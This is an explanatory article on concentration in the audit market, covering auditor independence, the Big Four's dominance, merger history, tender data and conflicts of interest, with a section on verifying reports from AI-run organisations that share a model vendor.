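# Audit market concentration and the scarcity of independent verifiers, from the Big Four to AI vendors

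## What does an auditor do, and what makes a verifier independent?

In a financial audit, accountants from outside an organisation examine its accounts and publish an opinion on whether the accounts give a fair picture. UK law requires every non-exempt company to have one each year. Four international networks, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC (the Big Four), audit almost all of the largest listed companies, and each also sells tax advice, consulting and other services to companies it might one day audit. A large company looking for an auditor with no other stake in its affairs therefore often has very few to choose from. Artificial intelligence may have a similar problem, because a handful of companies supply the leading AI models, and anyone who checks the reports of an organisation that runs on AI may depend on the same supplier as the organisation.

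Audits exist because the people who own a large company do not run it. The *Statutory audit services market study* (2019), by Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), calls this a "principal-agent" problem, because the owners want the managers to run the company for them but can see only part of what the managers do. Much of the owners' evidence comes from the annual accounts, which the managers prepare, and a manager who has had a bad year has a reason to make it look better. Lenders, suppliers and pension savers are in the same position, usually with less access. Honest managers also benefit from an outside check, because without one a careful investor would discount every company's figures, including theirs.

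### What an audit opinion promises

The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), says in *ISA (UK) 200* (2022) that the purpose of an audit is to raise the confidence of the people who use the accounts. Its American counterpart, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), requires the auditor in *AS 1000* to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no "material misstatement", whether from error or fraud, and then to express an opinion.

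An auditor promises only "reasonable assurance" that accounts are free of "material misstatement". The auditor's report in the accounts of an English water company's finance arm, Wessex Water (2023), uses typical wording when it describes reasonable assurance as a high level of assurance but "not a guarantee" that the audit will catch every material misstatement. A misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of people who rely on the accounts. In a company that earns £100 million, an auditor can let a £20,000 mistake pass, but not a £20 million one. An older US standard, the PCAOB's *AS 1001*, attributed the lack of certainty to the nature of audit evidence and the characteristics of fraud. People who commit fraud hide it, and some forge the documents that an auditor will ask to see.

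A clean opinion also does not mean that the company is well run or will survive. Accountants call the difference between what the public expects of an audit and what auditors undertake to do the "expectations gap". EY told the CMA that this gap was the fundamental cause of public concern about audit quality. The CMA agreed that audits cannot be expected to prevent companies from failing, but it did not accept that the gap fully explained the concern, because FRC inspectors had for years found audits in which the auditor did too little to challenge management.

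### The company chooses and pays its own auditor

The obvious flaw in the arrangement is that a company hires its own auditor. UK law gives shareholders a vote on the appointment, but the CMA found that in most cases this vote is a formality. It cited one recent exception, from May 2018, when SIG's shareholders refused to reappoint Deloitte after SIG admitted that it had overstated its profits.

Lawmakers' main answer has been the audit committee, a group of non-executive directors (board members who do not manage the company) that runs the selection of the auditor and oversees the audit. In the UK, such a committee must generally run the selection at public interest entities (companies with securities on a regulated market, banks and insurers). The CMA called this "only a partial solution". It asked 35 companies in the FTSE 350, the 350 largest companies listed in London, for the internal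 papers from their latest audit tender. Of the 24 that supplied them, 23 had listed "fit", "cultural fit" or "chemistry" among their criteria, while nine had listed scepticism or a readiness to challenge management. In one tender, a bidder scored well on "challenge and tension" but poorly on "culture and style", partly because it had made little effort to build relationships. The winner had the opposite profile, and its high mark for style almost made up for its low mark for challenge.

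KPMG and Deloitte disputed this reading, arguing that an audit team has to work with the company's staff and that a vague phrase like "cultural fit" is no evidence of a compliant auditor. They have a point about the phrase, since one committee chair took it to include the strength to make the right decisions. But the CMA read whole tender files and did not find that committees consistently put scepticism first. Price, which many critics suspect of driving the choice, seems to matter less. The winning bid was not the cheapest in 57 per cent of 229 FTSE 350 tenders with two or more bidders.

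Once the auditor is in place, the committee sees little of the work directly. Among the 18 companies with usable records, committee members spent an average of 23 hours a year on the statutory audit, and chairs spent 35. Total committee time ranged from fewer than 20 person-hours at one company to more than 400 at another. Committee chairs told a parliamentary inquiry that these figures surprised them. One investor, Sarasin, complained to the CMA that when committees review the auditor each year, they often rely on feedback from executives, whose work the auditor checks.

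### Independence in fact and in appearance

The worldwide ethics code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2024) divides auditor independence into two parts. Independence of mind, which US rules call independence in fact, means that the auditor can reach a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means that no circumstances exist that are so significant that a reasonable and informed outsider would probably conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been compromised.

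An auditor can be independent in mind but not in appearance, or the reverse. An auditor whose spouse owns shares in the client may judge the accounts fairly and still not appear independent. Another may have no tie to the client but lack independence of mind because they dislike confrontation. Rules deal mostly with appearance because investors and regulators can look up a shareholding or a consulting contract but cannot observe an auditor's state of mind.

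IESBA sorts the things that endanger independence into five threats.

| Threat | How it bends judgement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | The auditor stands to gain or lose from the result | The auditor owns shares in the client |
| Self-review | The auditor has to judge work that the auditor or a colleague did earlier | A firm installs a client's financial systems, then reports on how well they work |
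| Advocacy | The auditor has taken the client's side in public | The auditor promotes the client's shares |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the auditor too trusting | A team member has worked on the same client's audit for many years |
| Intimidation | Pressure deters the auditor from acting objectively | The client threatens to dismiss the auditor over a disagreement |

When a threat rises above an acceptable level, the accountant must remove its cause, apply a safeguard or turn the work down. One safeguard the code suggests is having a second firm redo part of the work. The self-interest threat also covers sales the firm hopes to make. *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights* (Hodge, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the FRC warned audit firms not to overhype their AI tools in order to sell clients additional services.

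The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, has a rule of its own for the auditors of companies that file with it. The SEC (2021) will not treat an accountant as independent if the accountant is incapable of objective and impartial judgement, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would think so. Either failing is enough. The rule then lists specific prohibitions (a firm may not hold any direct investment in an audit client, for instance), but no list can anticipate every case, so for the rest the Commission starts from four questions. Does the relationship or service

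- create a mutual or conflicting interest between accountant and client,
- put accountants in the position of auditing their own work,
- have them act as the client's management or employees, or
- make them advocates for the client?

Three of these questions match IESBA's self-interest, self-review and advocacy threats fairly closely. None specifically addresses familiarity or intimidation, though the reasonable-investor test is broad enough to cover them. Older SEC thinking went further. In a speech as an SEC commissioner, Cook (1950) treated negligence in a report as strong evidence that the accountant lacked independence, and argued that accountants forfeit their independence if they contract out of liability for negligence.

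Strict independence rules can limit a company's choice of auditor, because each prohibition can disqualify a candidate. In a June 2026 speech, Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, called auditor independence a cornerstone of investor protection and denied any plan to weaken it. *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* (Ho, 2026) reports that in the same speech he described meeting members of a company's audit committee who said the independence restrictions left them with no choice of auditor.

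### Finding an error and reporting it

Independence is worth having only for what it does to the audit. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined audit quality as the probability, as the market assesses it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, count this as one of the two most cited definitions. The other, from DeFond and Zhang in 2014, is "greater assurance of high financial reporting quality", which is broader and much harder to calculate with. DeAngelo's version is a product:

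$$\text{quality} = P(\text{find the error}) \times P(\text{report it, once found})$$

Suppose 100 companies each have a material error in their accounts. An auditor who finds 90 per cent of the errors and reports 90 per cent of those exposes 81. If the auditor is just as skilled but gives way to the client nine times out of ten, the number drops to 9. An auditor who reports every error found, but finds only 9 in 100, also exposes 9. Being good at either finding or reporting errors does little to make up for weakness in the other. If the auditor who gives way nine times out of ten found all 100 errors instead of 90, only one more would be exposed.

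The reader of the accounts sees only a clean opinion. If one company in ten has a material error and auditors never raise a false alarm, an auditor who reports 81 per cent of errors will issue 919 clean opinions among 1,000 companies, of which 19, or about 2 per cent, are wrong. An auditor who reports 9 per cent will issue 991, of which 91, or about 9 per cent, are wrong. That is hardly better than the 10 per cent a reader would have assumed without an audit.

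These sums help explain an apparent contradiction in the US evidence. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, found the accuracy of audit opinions "extraordinarily high", and put the market value lost around the disclosure of material restatements at about 2.5 basis points (0.025 per cent) of average annual market value. Yet PCAOB inspectors were reporting a deficiency rate of 46 per cent, which the board's chair called "unacceptably high". Both can be true because most accounts contain no material error, so a clean opinion on them is right however little work went into it. If only 3 companies in 100 had material errors, an auditor who signed everything unread would be right 97 times in 100. Restatements also count only the errors that somebody eventually found. On the other hand, the prospect of an audit probably keeps some managers honest, and counting wrong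 opinions doesn't measure that benefit.

Independence most directly affects the chance that an auditor reports a problem. It can also affect the chance of finding one, since an auditor who would rather not know can choose not to look very hard.

### Measuring concentration

How many verifiers a market offers is a separate matter from how good they are. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares in per cent:

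$$\text{HHI} = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2$$

If three firms have shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the index is 50² + 30² + 20² = 3,800. Three equal firms would give about 3,333, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index, here about 2.6. Squaring gives larger firms more weight, so the firm with half the market contributes nearly two thirds of the index.

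The HHI does not measure conflicts of interest. If the firm with half the market has just built a company's accounting system, it cannot audit that company. The company then has only two firms to choose from, but the HHI is still 3,800.

### Organisations run by AI

In an AI-run organisation, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) do most of the work and write most of the reports, with few people involved. The reporter is the organisation that makes a statement about itself, and the verifier is whoever checks that statement for others. In an ordinary audit, the reporter is the company and the verifier is its audit firm. The vendor is the company that supplies the AI model a reporter or verifier relies on. Traditional auditing has no close equivalent to the vendor, except perhaps the makers of accounting software.

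The PCAOB's *Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency* cites a press report that companies were using generative AI to help draft their financial reports and gather information for journal entries, and that some planned to have it write the first draft of their financial statements. Accountants and auditors adopted these tools largely without new regulatory requirements, as Ho noted in *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*. On 3 December 2026, Hohl stated that a company's management remains responsible for accounts prepared with AI and cannot pass that responsibility to the technology vendor, according to *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026), by the Chinese outlet 观点新媒体. Holding management responsible does not help an outsider find a false figure.

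In a company staffed by people, employees do a good deal of informal checking. A warehouse manager notices that stock listed in the books is not on the shelves, a clerk queries an invoice, or someone resigns and talks. When AI agents do the buying, selling and bookkeeping, few people are close enough to the work to notice anything. Even those nominally in charge are in roughly the position shareholders have always been in, because they know the organisation through its own reports. They can question the agents, but the answers are more statements from the same source. How far they can rely on those statements depends mostly on who checked them and how well.

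Existing independence rules only partly cover a reporter and a verifier that use the same vendor. The SEC's four questions all concern ties between the accountant and the client, but a reporter and a verifier that share a vendor may have no dealings with each other. The IESBA code comes somewhat closer. It lists undue reliance on technology among the things that can compromise objectivity, and it includes a warning about automation bias, the tendency to favour a system's output even when other information casts doubt on it. Neither provision addresses two parties relying on the same system. If the shared model tends to miss the same things on both sides, a verifier could be willing to report an error and still never find it.

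## Why do four firms audit almost all large companies?

In 2024 the Big Four carried out 87 per cent of FTSE 350 audits and earned 98 per cent of the fees, according to the FRC's *Audit market and competition developments* (2025). Bloomberg Tax's *Big Four Firms Dominate UK Audit Market, Smaller Firms Gain Work* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Deloitte, KPMG and PwC each had 25 clients in the FTSE 100, the hundred largest companies listed in London, and EY had 22, which left three for other firms. In the FTSE 250, the next 250 companies, mid-sized firms had 43 clients, of which BDO had 24. Firms outside the Big Four therefore audited 46 of the 350 companies, or 13 per cent, the same share as in 2024.

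PwC earned 27 per cent of FTSE 350 audit fees in 2024, Deloitte and KPMG 24 per cent each, and EY 23 per cent. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for the four is

$$27^2 + 24^2 + 24^2 + 23^2 = 2{,}410$$

The other firms' 2 per cent adds at most 4 points to the index. Four equal firms sharing the whole market would score 2,500, so this market is very close to that. It is less concentrated when measured by number of clients. PwC had 28 per cent of the audits, EY 23, KPMG 19 and Deloitte 17, which puts the index between 1,963 and 2,132, depending on how the other firms share the remaining 13 per cent. A market of five equal firms would score about the same.

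The two measures differ because challenger firms (audit firms outside the Big Four that compete for listed companies, such as BDO and Grant Thornton) mostly audit the smaller companies in the FTSE 350. Companies in the index paid £1.37 billion in audit fees in 2024, an average of roughly £4.4 million per Big Four audit and £0.6 million per audit by other firms. The ten largest fees made up 31 per cent of the total, averaging more than £40 million each. Counting clients gives a £600,000 audit the same weight as a £40 million one. The count is a fair guide to how many boards have been willing to hire a challenger, but fees are a better guide to which firms can audit a multinational bank. However, fees overstate the share of work done by firms that charge more for the same work.

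The gap between the Big Four's share of audits and their share of fees is even wider among smaller companies. Across all UK public interest entities, the FRC found that firms outside the Big Four did 40 per cent of the audits in 2024 but earned about 9 per cent of the fees. In the EU in 2021, the Big Four did 59 per cent of such audits and earned 86 per cent of the revenue, according to the European Commission's *Joint Report on developments in the EU market for statutory audit services* (2024). In 13 of the countries it covered, the Big Four were not the four largest firms by number of audits. More recently, Ideagen's *2025 European audit trends report* (2025) put their share of audit fees across Europe's regulated markets at 90 per cent.

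The United States follows the same pattern. Ideagen's *Who audits public companies 2026* (2026) counts 230 audit firms serving 6,286 SEC-registered companies, but the Big Four audit about 90 per cent of "large accelerated filers", the SEC's category for the largest. Their share of all US audit fees was lower, at 69 per cent in the 2025 financial year, because that total includes thousands of small companies. Ideagen's *Audit fee trends 2026* (2026) shows that their share of fees has stayed close to that level for two decades.

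### From eight firms to four

Before 1987, eight large international firms competed for big audits. Three mergers among them and one collapse reduced the number to four. The dates below come mainly from the GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), a study the US Congress ordered from its investigative office after the collapse.

| Date | Event | Large firms left |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Peat Marwick Mitchell joins with KMG Main Hurdman, the US affiliate of a European firm, to form KPMG | 8 |
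| June 1989 | Ernst & Whinney and Arthur Young form Ernst & Young (now EY) | 7 |
| August 1989 | Deloitte Haskins & Sells and Touche Ross form Deloitte & Touche | 6 |
| 1998 | Price Waterhouse and Coopers & Lybrand form PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) | 5 |
| 2002 | Arthur Andersen dissolves | 4 |

Partners involved in the mergers told the GAO that they had merged mainly to follow their clients abroad. Ernst & Whinney, for instance, had an established network around the Pacific that Arthur Young lacked. Price Waterhouse was strong in South America and Coopers & Lybrand in Europe. The firms also needed money for computer systems and new audit methods. As partnerships, they could not raise it by selling shares, but merging let them pool their partners' capital. Some also wanted to build up their consulting, which grew from 11 per cent of the large firms' revenue in 1975 to 45 per cent in 1998.

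Each merger also put pressure on the firms that had not merged, some of which feared that their foreign affiliates would leave for a bigger network. In 1989 Deloitte Haskins & Sells and Touche Ross, ranked seventh and eighth in the United States, merged to become the third largest. That left Price Waterhouse and Coopers & Lybrand as the two smallest of the remaining six, and they merged nine years later. Andersen and Price Waterhouse had also planned to merge but called it off in September 1989. Ernst & Young and KPMG dropped their own merger plan after competition authorities in Washington and Brussels had begun to study it. If those two firms had merged, Andersen's collapse would have left three firms.

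It is unclear whether the mergers harmed clients, even though they concentrated the market. *The Effect of the Big Eight Accounting Firm Mergers on the Market*, which used data on 1,978 firms over 12 years, found that the 1989 mergers lowered the marginal cost of auditing large clients. It found no evidence that they were anticompetitive, though they did not reduce costs for every type of client. In 2003, the GAO also found no evidence that competition had suffered. Its simple model, in which companies choose auditors on price alone, produced market shares close to the real ones. This is weak evidence of competition, because it shows only that price competition could have produced such a market. Both studies also provide little evidence about a market of four firms, because the 1989 mergers left six and the GAO was writing a year after Andersen disappeared.

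Andersen was the fourth-largest accounting firm in the United States and the auditor of Enron, an energy company that had misreported its profits. In 2002 prosecutors indicted Andersen for obstruction of justice, and clients, partners and staff left in large numbers. A jury convicted the firm that June of destroying documents related to Enron, and around 28,000 people lost their jobs, according to The Spokesman-Review. The firm dissolved within the year, before the Supreme Court overturned the conviction.

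Andersen's closure gave smaller firms a chance to win clients, since all of Andersen's had to find a new auditor at about the same time. But only 13 per cent of its former clients in the GAO's data moved to a firm outside the Big Four, and the largest ones went to the Big Four.

### Why no fifth firm has emerged

A company with subsidiaries in forty countries needs an auditor with people in most of them. In 2002 the Big Four had, on average, almost three times as many partners worldwide as the next three firms and more than five times as many other professional staff. KPMG, the smallest of the four in the United States, had $3.2 billion in revenue there, while Grant Thornton, the fifth-largest firm, had $400 million. The GAO simulated mergers among the smaller firms and found that the merged firms would still generally lack the resources to compete for larger clients.

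Those figures are old, but the challengers BDO and Grant Thornton still accepted the basic point in 2019, when both told the CMA that they could audit all but the largest and most complex companies. The Big Four's worldwide networks therefore explain much of their dominance in the FTSE 100, but less of it in the FTSE 250, where many companies are much simpler to audit.

A large client can also threaten a smaller audit firm's independence. Mondi, a packaging group that considered Grant Thornton and BDO in 2015, told the CMA that its fee would have been a significant part of such a firm's income and could have affected the firm's independence. This is the self-interest threat in the IESBA code. Unlike a firm with hundreds of large clients, a firm with three may not be able to afford to lose one over a disagreement about the accounts.

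Fixed costs are another barrier for smaller firms. Audit software, training and industry specialists cost much the same whether a firm has five large clients or fifty, so a firm with five must recover more from each. Recruiting experienced people is also slow. Mazars told the CMA about an audit partner it had wanted to hire from another firm, who faced two years' notice on a fraction of normal pay. Partnerships long struggled to raise capital, although private equity has begun to change that. Grant Thornton's UK firm sold a stake to the investor Cinven in 2024 (The Irish Times, *Grant Thornton seeks tougher UK regulation as it tries to win*, 2026).

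Even bidding for an audit is expensive. When Grant Thornton stopped bidding for FTSE 350 audits in 2018, its chief executive put the cost of a tender at around £300,000, according to Kingsley Napley's *Will Grant Thornton be the catalyst for change in the audit market*. The CMA found that challengers won about 10 per cent of their bids and the Big Four about 30 per cent. If every bid costs £300,000, a challenger spends about £3 million for each audit it wins, and a Big Four firm about £1 million. The average challenger fee is about £0.6 million a year, so a challenger would need about five years of fees to cover its bidding costs. This estimate is rough because the £300,000 is one firm's figure from 2018, the fee is from 2024, and smaller audits are probably cheaper to bid for. Still, the CMA's conclusion that challengers' reluctance to bid was rational looks right.

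### Liability

Winning a large audit brings legal risk as well as income. Many of the mid-sized American firms that the GAO interviewed said that litigation risk and insurance costs made large public companies less attractive than other ways to grow. British challenger firms also complained to the CMA about fines. Recent fines on Big Four firms had been 0.4 to 1.2 per cent of the firm's annual UK audit fees. Grant Thornton's two fines for breaching independence rules were 1.8 and 2.5 per cent of its fees, with no suggestion that the audits had failed.

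After fines and lawsuits over its work for companies including the café chain Patisserie Valerie, Grant Thornton dropped more than 70 per cent of its top audit clients between 2016 and 2022, leaving it with 20 public interest entities. In 2023 its regulator, the FRC, moved it out of "tier one", the group of firms it supervises most closely. The move was meant only to reflect the firm's smaller portfolio, but some prospective clients read it as a poor rating, and Grant Thornton spent years asking the FRC for more scrutiny. It has since won audits from companies including Raspberry Pi and SSP Group, and the FRC is expected to stop using tiers in its public reports.

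### Experience and caution

Companies that rule out a challenger firm often cite its lack of experience. The CMA called this a "chicken and egg" problem, because a firm can only get experience of auditing large listed companies by auditing them. Audit committees have little objective information about the quality of challengers, so they rely on a firm's size and client list. BDO called these "false proxies" and said they correlated only weakly with audit quality.

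Caution may matter as much as information. If a company's accounts turn out to be wrong, nobody is likely to blame the audit committee for choosing a Big Four firm. Several people compared this to the saying that nobody was ever fired for buying IBM. The CMA found no clear evidence of this effect in the tender documents it read, but a committee would be unlikely to write down that it wanted to avoid blame.

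Investors can make audit committees more cautious about choosing a firm outside the Big Four. In at least one case, a committee preferred a challenger but dropped it after investors intervened. When the pub chain JD Wetherspoon chose Grant Thornton over a Big Four firm, an adviser suggested that the committee chair write to the ten largest shareholders to explain the decision. None of them replied, so in that case shareholders seem to have objected less than the adviser feared. Lenders have also played a part. Accountancy Age's *GT seeks limit on Big Four market share* reported that, at the time of a House of Lords inquiry into the Big Four's dominance, Grant Thornton complained about clauses in bank loans that required the borrower to use a Big Four auditor.

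Familiarity probably helps the Big Four too. A survey cited by the CMA found that 64 per cent of FTSE 100 audit committee chairs had once worked for one of them. Most chairs therefore know the Big Four from the inside, and probably few know BDO in the same way. The figure would probably be high even if no committee favoured its members' old firms, because the Big Four train a large share of Britain's senior finance professionals.

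### Are these barriers, or just the result of competition?

KPMG told the CMA that none of this amounts to a barrier. It argued that the challengers' position reflects market forces, including competition to hire the best people, and that those forces raise quality. The CMA replied that under its guidelines the cost of acquiring a reputation is a natural barrier to entry, and that a firm already in the market can have a "first-mover" advantage if newcomers need experience to compete.

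Recent inspections suggest that companies are often right to think that challengers do worse audits. In US inspections for 2025, the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 8 per cent of the Big Four audits it examined, against 34 per cent at BDO and 33 per cent at Grant Thornton, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026). The PCAOB picks many audits because they look risky, so these are not average failure rates, but the gap is still large. In Britain, the FRC also finds that the largest firms outperform the smaller ones, and links this to differences in investment, governance and audit infrastructure, according to Scottish Financial News' *FRC says audit quality improving but consistency remains a challenge* (2026).

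These inspection results strengthen KPMG's case, since a committee should avoid a firm with weak inspections. But they also fit the CMA's account, because a firm with few large clients has less money to spend on audit systems. The CMA thought that challengers with a better chance of winning would invest enough to overcome many of their other disadvantages. If so, four firms can dominate the market even when each committee chooses sensibly. All 29 FTSE 350 companies that changed auditor in 2024 went from one Big Four firm to another.

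### If one of the four failed

The audit market could not easily absorb the loss of one of the four firms. If KPMG disappeared and the other three divided its FTSE 350 fees equally, the concentration index would rise from about 2,410 to 3,210, equivalent to a market of 3.1 equal firms. Some companies would then have no choice of auditor, since conflicts of interest and rotation rules already exclude some of the four. The CMA did not think a market of three would be sustainable, and Deloitte said that the failure of a Big Four firm could be catastrophic. Competition authorities might be able to block a rival from taking over a failed firm wholesale, but they could do much less if its partners and staff moved gradually to the other three over several months.

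The CMA considered the four firms resilient against failure. Companies must by law have an auditor, large ones have few alternatives, and switching takes time, so a firm in trouble has a chance to recover. Clients also tend to judge the partner and team they know, so a scandal in one part of a firm need not drive away clients of the other parts. PwC argued that even if one national firm failed, its global network could return with a new affiliate, as had happened in Japan.

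There have been close calls, however. In 2002 the insurer Equitable Life sued EY for over £2 billion, more than EY's insurance could have covered. EY said it struggled to attract new partners until Equitable dropped the claim in 2005.

The same scarcity can weaken discipline on auditors. A poor auditor keeps its clients if they have no better alternative. The CMA learned of one audit committee that worried a bidder might lose its capacity to audit the sector if it lost the tender, leaving less choice next time. Regulators could similarly be tempted to go easy on a firm because the market has too few firms to lose one.

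### The KPMG case of 2005

In the best-known example, KPMG's US firm designed and sold illegal tax shelters to wealthy clients from 1996 to 2003. It admitted to a fraud that generated at least $11 billion in false tax losses and, according to court papers, cost the government at least $2.5 billion in tax. These figures come from the IRS's announcement of the settlement, *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005).

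Prosecutors charged KPMG with conspiracy but agreed to defer prosecution until the end of 2006 and drop the charge if the firm kept to the agreement. KPMG had to pay $456 million, more than three times the $128 million it earned in fees from the four tax shelters at issue. It also had to close two parts of its tax practice and accept a government-appointed monitor for three years. Prosecutors indicted nine people, seven of them former KPMG partners, including a former deputy chairman. KPMG complied, and in January 2007 the court agreed to drop the charge, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. drops criminal case against KPMG*.

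It is unclear whether the government held back to avoid losing another audit firm. In *Prepared Remarks of Attorney General Alberto R. Gonzales at the Press Conference*, Gonzales (2005) said that convicting an organisation can hurt innocent workers and "can even have an impact on the national economy". He did not mention Andersen or the number of audit firms, and Rediff (2005) reported that other officials also refrained from linking the settlement to earlier cases. But before the deal, William Mateja, a former Justice Department official, had predicted that prosecutors would be "extremely careful" about indicting KPMG after what happened to Andersen. The Royal Gazette, which quoted him, noted that deferred prosecutions had become increasingly common over the previous year.

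Prosecutors were using such agreements more widely, so they might have offered KPMG one even if there had been ten large audit firms. Andersen's collapse probably influenced their decision, but the official statements show only a general concern about the damage a conviction would do. The scarcity of large audit firms may have protected KPMG from a conviction that might have destroyed it, but the firm still received a heavy penalty.

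In Britain the CMA found no evidence that the FRC would have imposed larger fines if it had worried less about a firm collapsing, and the FRC denied that the concern constrained it. The FRC's largest fine in the period, £6.5 million after a discount, was several times the PCAOB's largest, $1.5 million. Such evidence can't rule out unspoken caution. FRC fines had been below 0.5 per cent of the firms' annual UK revenue, far too small to endanger them, so they didn't test whether the FRC would risk a collapse. The CMA warned that the problem could grow if penalties became tougher while challengers still couldn't take on complex audits.

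## Why can a company with four possible auditors find only one or two free to act?

A company that will consider only the Big Four often loses one or two of them before anybody bids. The law may bar the current auditor from continuing. A second firm may be doing the company's tax work, which its auditor is not allowed to do. A third may earn more from advising the company than it could from auditing it, and the fourth may be short of staff. In 2026 Kurt Hohl described an extreme case, an American audit committee whose members said independence restrictions had left them no choice.

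### How the list gets shorter

Mandatory rotation eventually bars the incumbent from bidding. Under rules that came from the EU, a public interest entity must put its audit out to tender at least every ten years and change its auditor at least every 20. The incumbent can bid again after ten years but not after 20, so at that point a company that trusts only the Big Four has at most three candidates. Three of the four firms gave the CMA usable records of the FTSE 350 tenders since 2013 in which they had not bid. They named 82 tenders between them, probably an undercount, because some firms could not trace every tender they had missed. Rotation explained about 40 per cent of the cases for which they gave a reason.

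Foreign rules can have the same effect. The information company RELX is also listed in the Netherlands, and the requirements of that listing prevented it from inviting its incumbent auditor, Deloitte. Its directors then concluded that a firm outside the "Big 3" was unlikely to be able to do the audit.

Companies know years ahead when rotation is due, so rotation alone should cause little trouble. But it rules out the current auditor, and conflicts of interest rule out other firms too. The auditor of a public interest entity may not sell it certain services, including tax and valuation work. It may sell the entity other non-audit services, but only up to 70 per cent of the average audit fee over the past three years. The CMA found that the bans were usually a bigger obstacle than the cap.

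Two transport companies told the CMA that these rules had limited their choice. Thomas Cook, the travel group, could not consider Deloitte, which was already giving it tax advice. When Go-Ahead, which runs buses and trains, put its audit out to tender, two firms withdrew because of services they provided to the group and its subsidiaries.

The rules cover services that any firm in the auditor's international network sells to the company or its parent, including work done in another country by people who would have no role in the audit. If a network's Canadian firm values property for a British company's parent, the network's London firm may be unable to take the audit. The worldwide networks that let the Big Four audit multinationals therefore also make conflicts more likely.

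A firm can often make itself eligible by ending its other work for the company, which people in the industry call "cleaning" the conflict. One company invited firms to bid on the understanding that the winner would hand over its other work as necessary, and said this let it choose the best auditor. The accountancy body ACCA doubted that the Big Four's mix of businesses reduced choice much, and argued that managing conflicts was the audit committee's job. That argument is fair when the committee starts early and the other work is routine. But some committee chairs told the CMA that they did not want to replace an adviser partway through a project lasting several years, and one of them left the adviser off the list for the audit.

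The adviser may not want to switch either. Suppose a firm makes £1 million a year in profit from advising a company and would make £450,000 from auditing it. If it had to give up all the advisory work to take the audit, its profit from that company would fall by more than half. Some firms will still prefer the audit, because it can last up to 20 years while an advisory project may be over in two. The CMA listed the risk of losing more lucrative advisory work among the things that hold challenger firms back too. In 2019 it expected the problem to grow, because EY, KPMG and PwC had promised to stop selling non-essential services to the companies they audited, so they would have to give up more work to take on an audit.

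Some firms decline to bid even when they have no conflict of interest. One FTSE 350 company invited five firms and received two proposals, although none of the three that declined was selling it other services. At another company, one firm dropped out because it lacked the staff and thought the bid too expensive, and a second because it did not want to add to an exposure it already had. EY told the CMA that it tries to keep a balanced set of audit clients so that trouble in one sector does not hurt it too badly. It added that the banking regulator would probably not want a single firm to dominate the audits of high-street banks. The firm with the most banking experience may therefore have a reason to decline a bank's invitation.

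Challengers could fill some of these gaps, but companies approached at least one challenger in only about 30 per cent of FTSE 350 tenders between 2013 and 2018, and a challenger submitted a proposal in fewer than 20 per cent. BDO said that before bidding it considers which other firms the company is likely to invite and how well they know the audit committee.

### What the British tender data show

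The CMA collected records of 250 FTSE 350 tenders held since January 2013, and about 25 per cent had fewer than three bidders. The true share may be lower, because the firms left some of their bids out of the records, but KPMG's own analysis gave a similar result. Audit committee chairs generally thought three bidders were enough and worried when they had only two credible ones. FRC guidance describes three or four as typical. The law requires the committee to put at least two firms before the full board and justify its preference, so a company with only one willing firm may have a legal problem as well as a weak bargaining position.

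The CMA also looked closely at 24 companies, five of which had a choice of two firms. One of these five companies invited five firms, and three said they could not confirm their independence under the new EU rules. Another had to replace its auditor, and a second firm declined partly because it would have had to stop auditing several pension schemes whose money the company managed. A firm's other audits, as well as its consulting, can therefore create a conflict.

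When a company invited one of the Big Four and the firm did not bid, the firm cited its non-audit services about 57 per cent of the time. No other reason accounted for more than about 10 per cent. Rotation was the most common reason for missing a tender overall, but companies seldom invite an incumbent that the law bars, so rotation mostly drops out of the count for invited firms. The 57 per cent includes both firms that could not end their other work in time and firms that preferred to keep it, and more notice would help only the first group.

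The auditors disputed the conclusion that choice was limited. KPMG said that most companies had at least three bidders, and argued that this was enough competition to make firms invest in quality. It also noted that the CMA's predecessor, the Competition Commission, had found in 2013 that competition in tenders was strong. PwC called competition for large audits "fierce". The CMA agreed that most companies had at least three bidders, but replied that the rules had changed since 2013. It said mandatory rotation and tighter limits on non-audit services had fixed some old problems but made the lack of choice worse.

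Both descriptions fit the data. Most committees in the sample were content, including some with only two bidders, and one of those committees thought both bids were compelling. Two good bids may well be enough to get a good auditor, but a company with two candidates can't easily dismiss the winner a few years later, because the loser may by then have sold it a tax project or run short of staff. The data end in 2018, when the Big Four did 97 per cent of FTSE 350 audits. Their share has since fallen to 87 per cent, so smaller companies in the index probably have somewhat more choice than these data suggest.

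### How quickly conflicts use up four firms

Suppose that rotation bars one of the Big Four, that the company will not consider a challenger, and that each of the other three has a 40 per cent chance of a conflict, independently of the rest. If $p$ is the chance of a conflict, the chance that exactly $k$ of the three firms are eligible is

$$P(k) = \binom{3}{k}(1-p)^k\,p^{3-k}$$

With $p = 0.4$, the chance that no firm is eligible is 0.4³, or 6.4 per cent. The chance that exactly one is eligible is 3 × 0.6 × 0.4², or 28.8 per cent. Two firms are eligible 43.2 per cent of the time, and all three 21.6 per cent. So a company with nominally four auditors to choose from has just one or two eligible firms in 72 per cent of cases.

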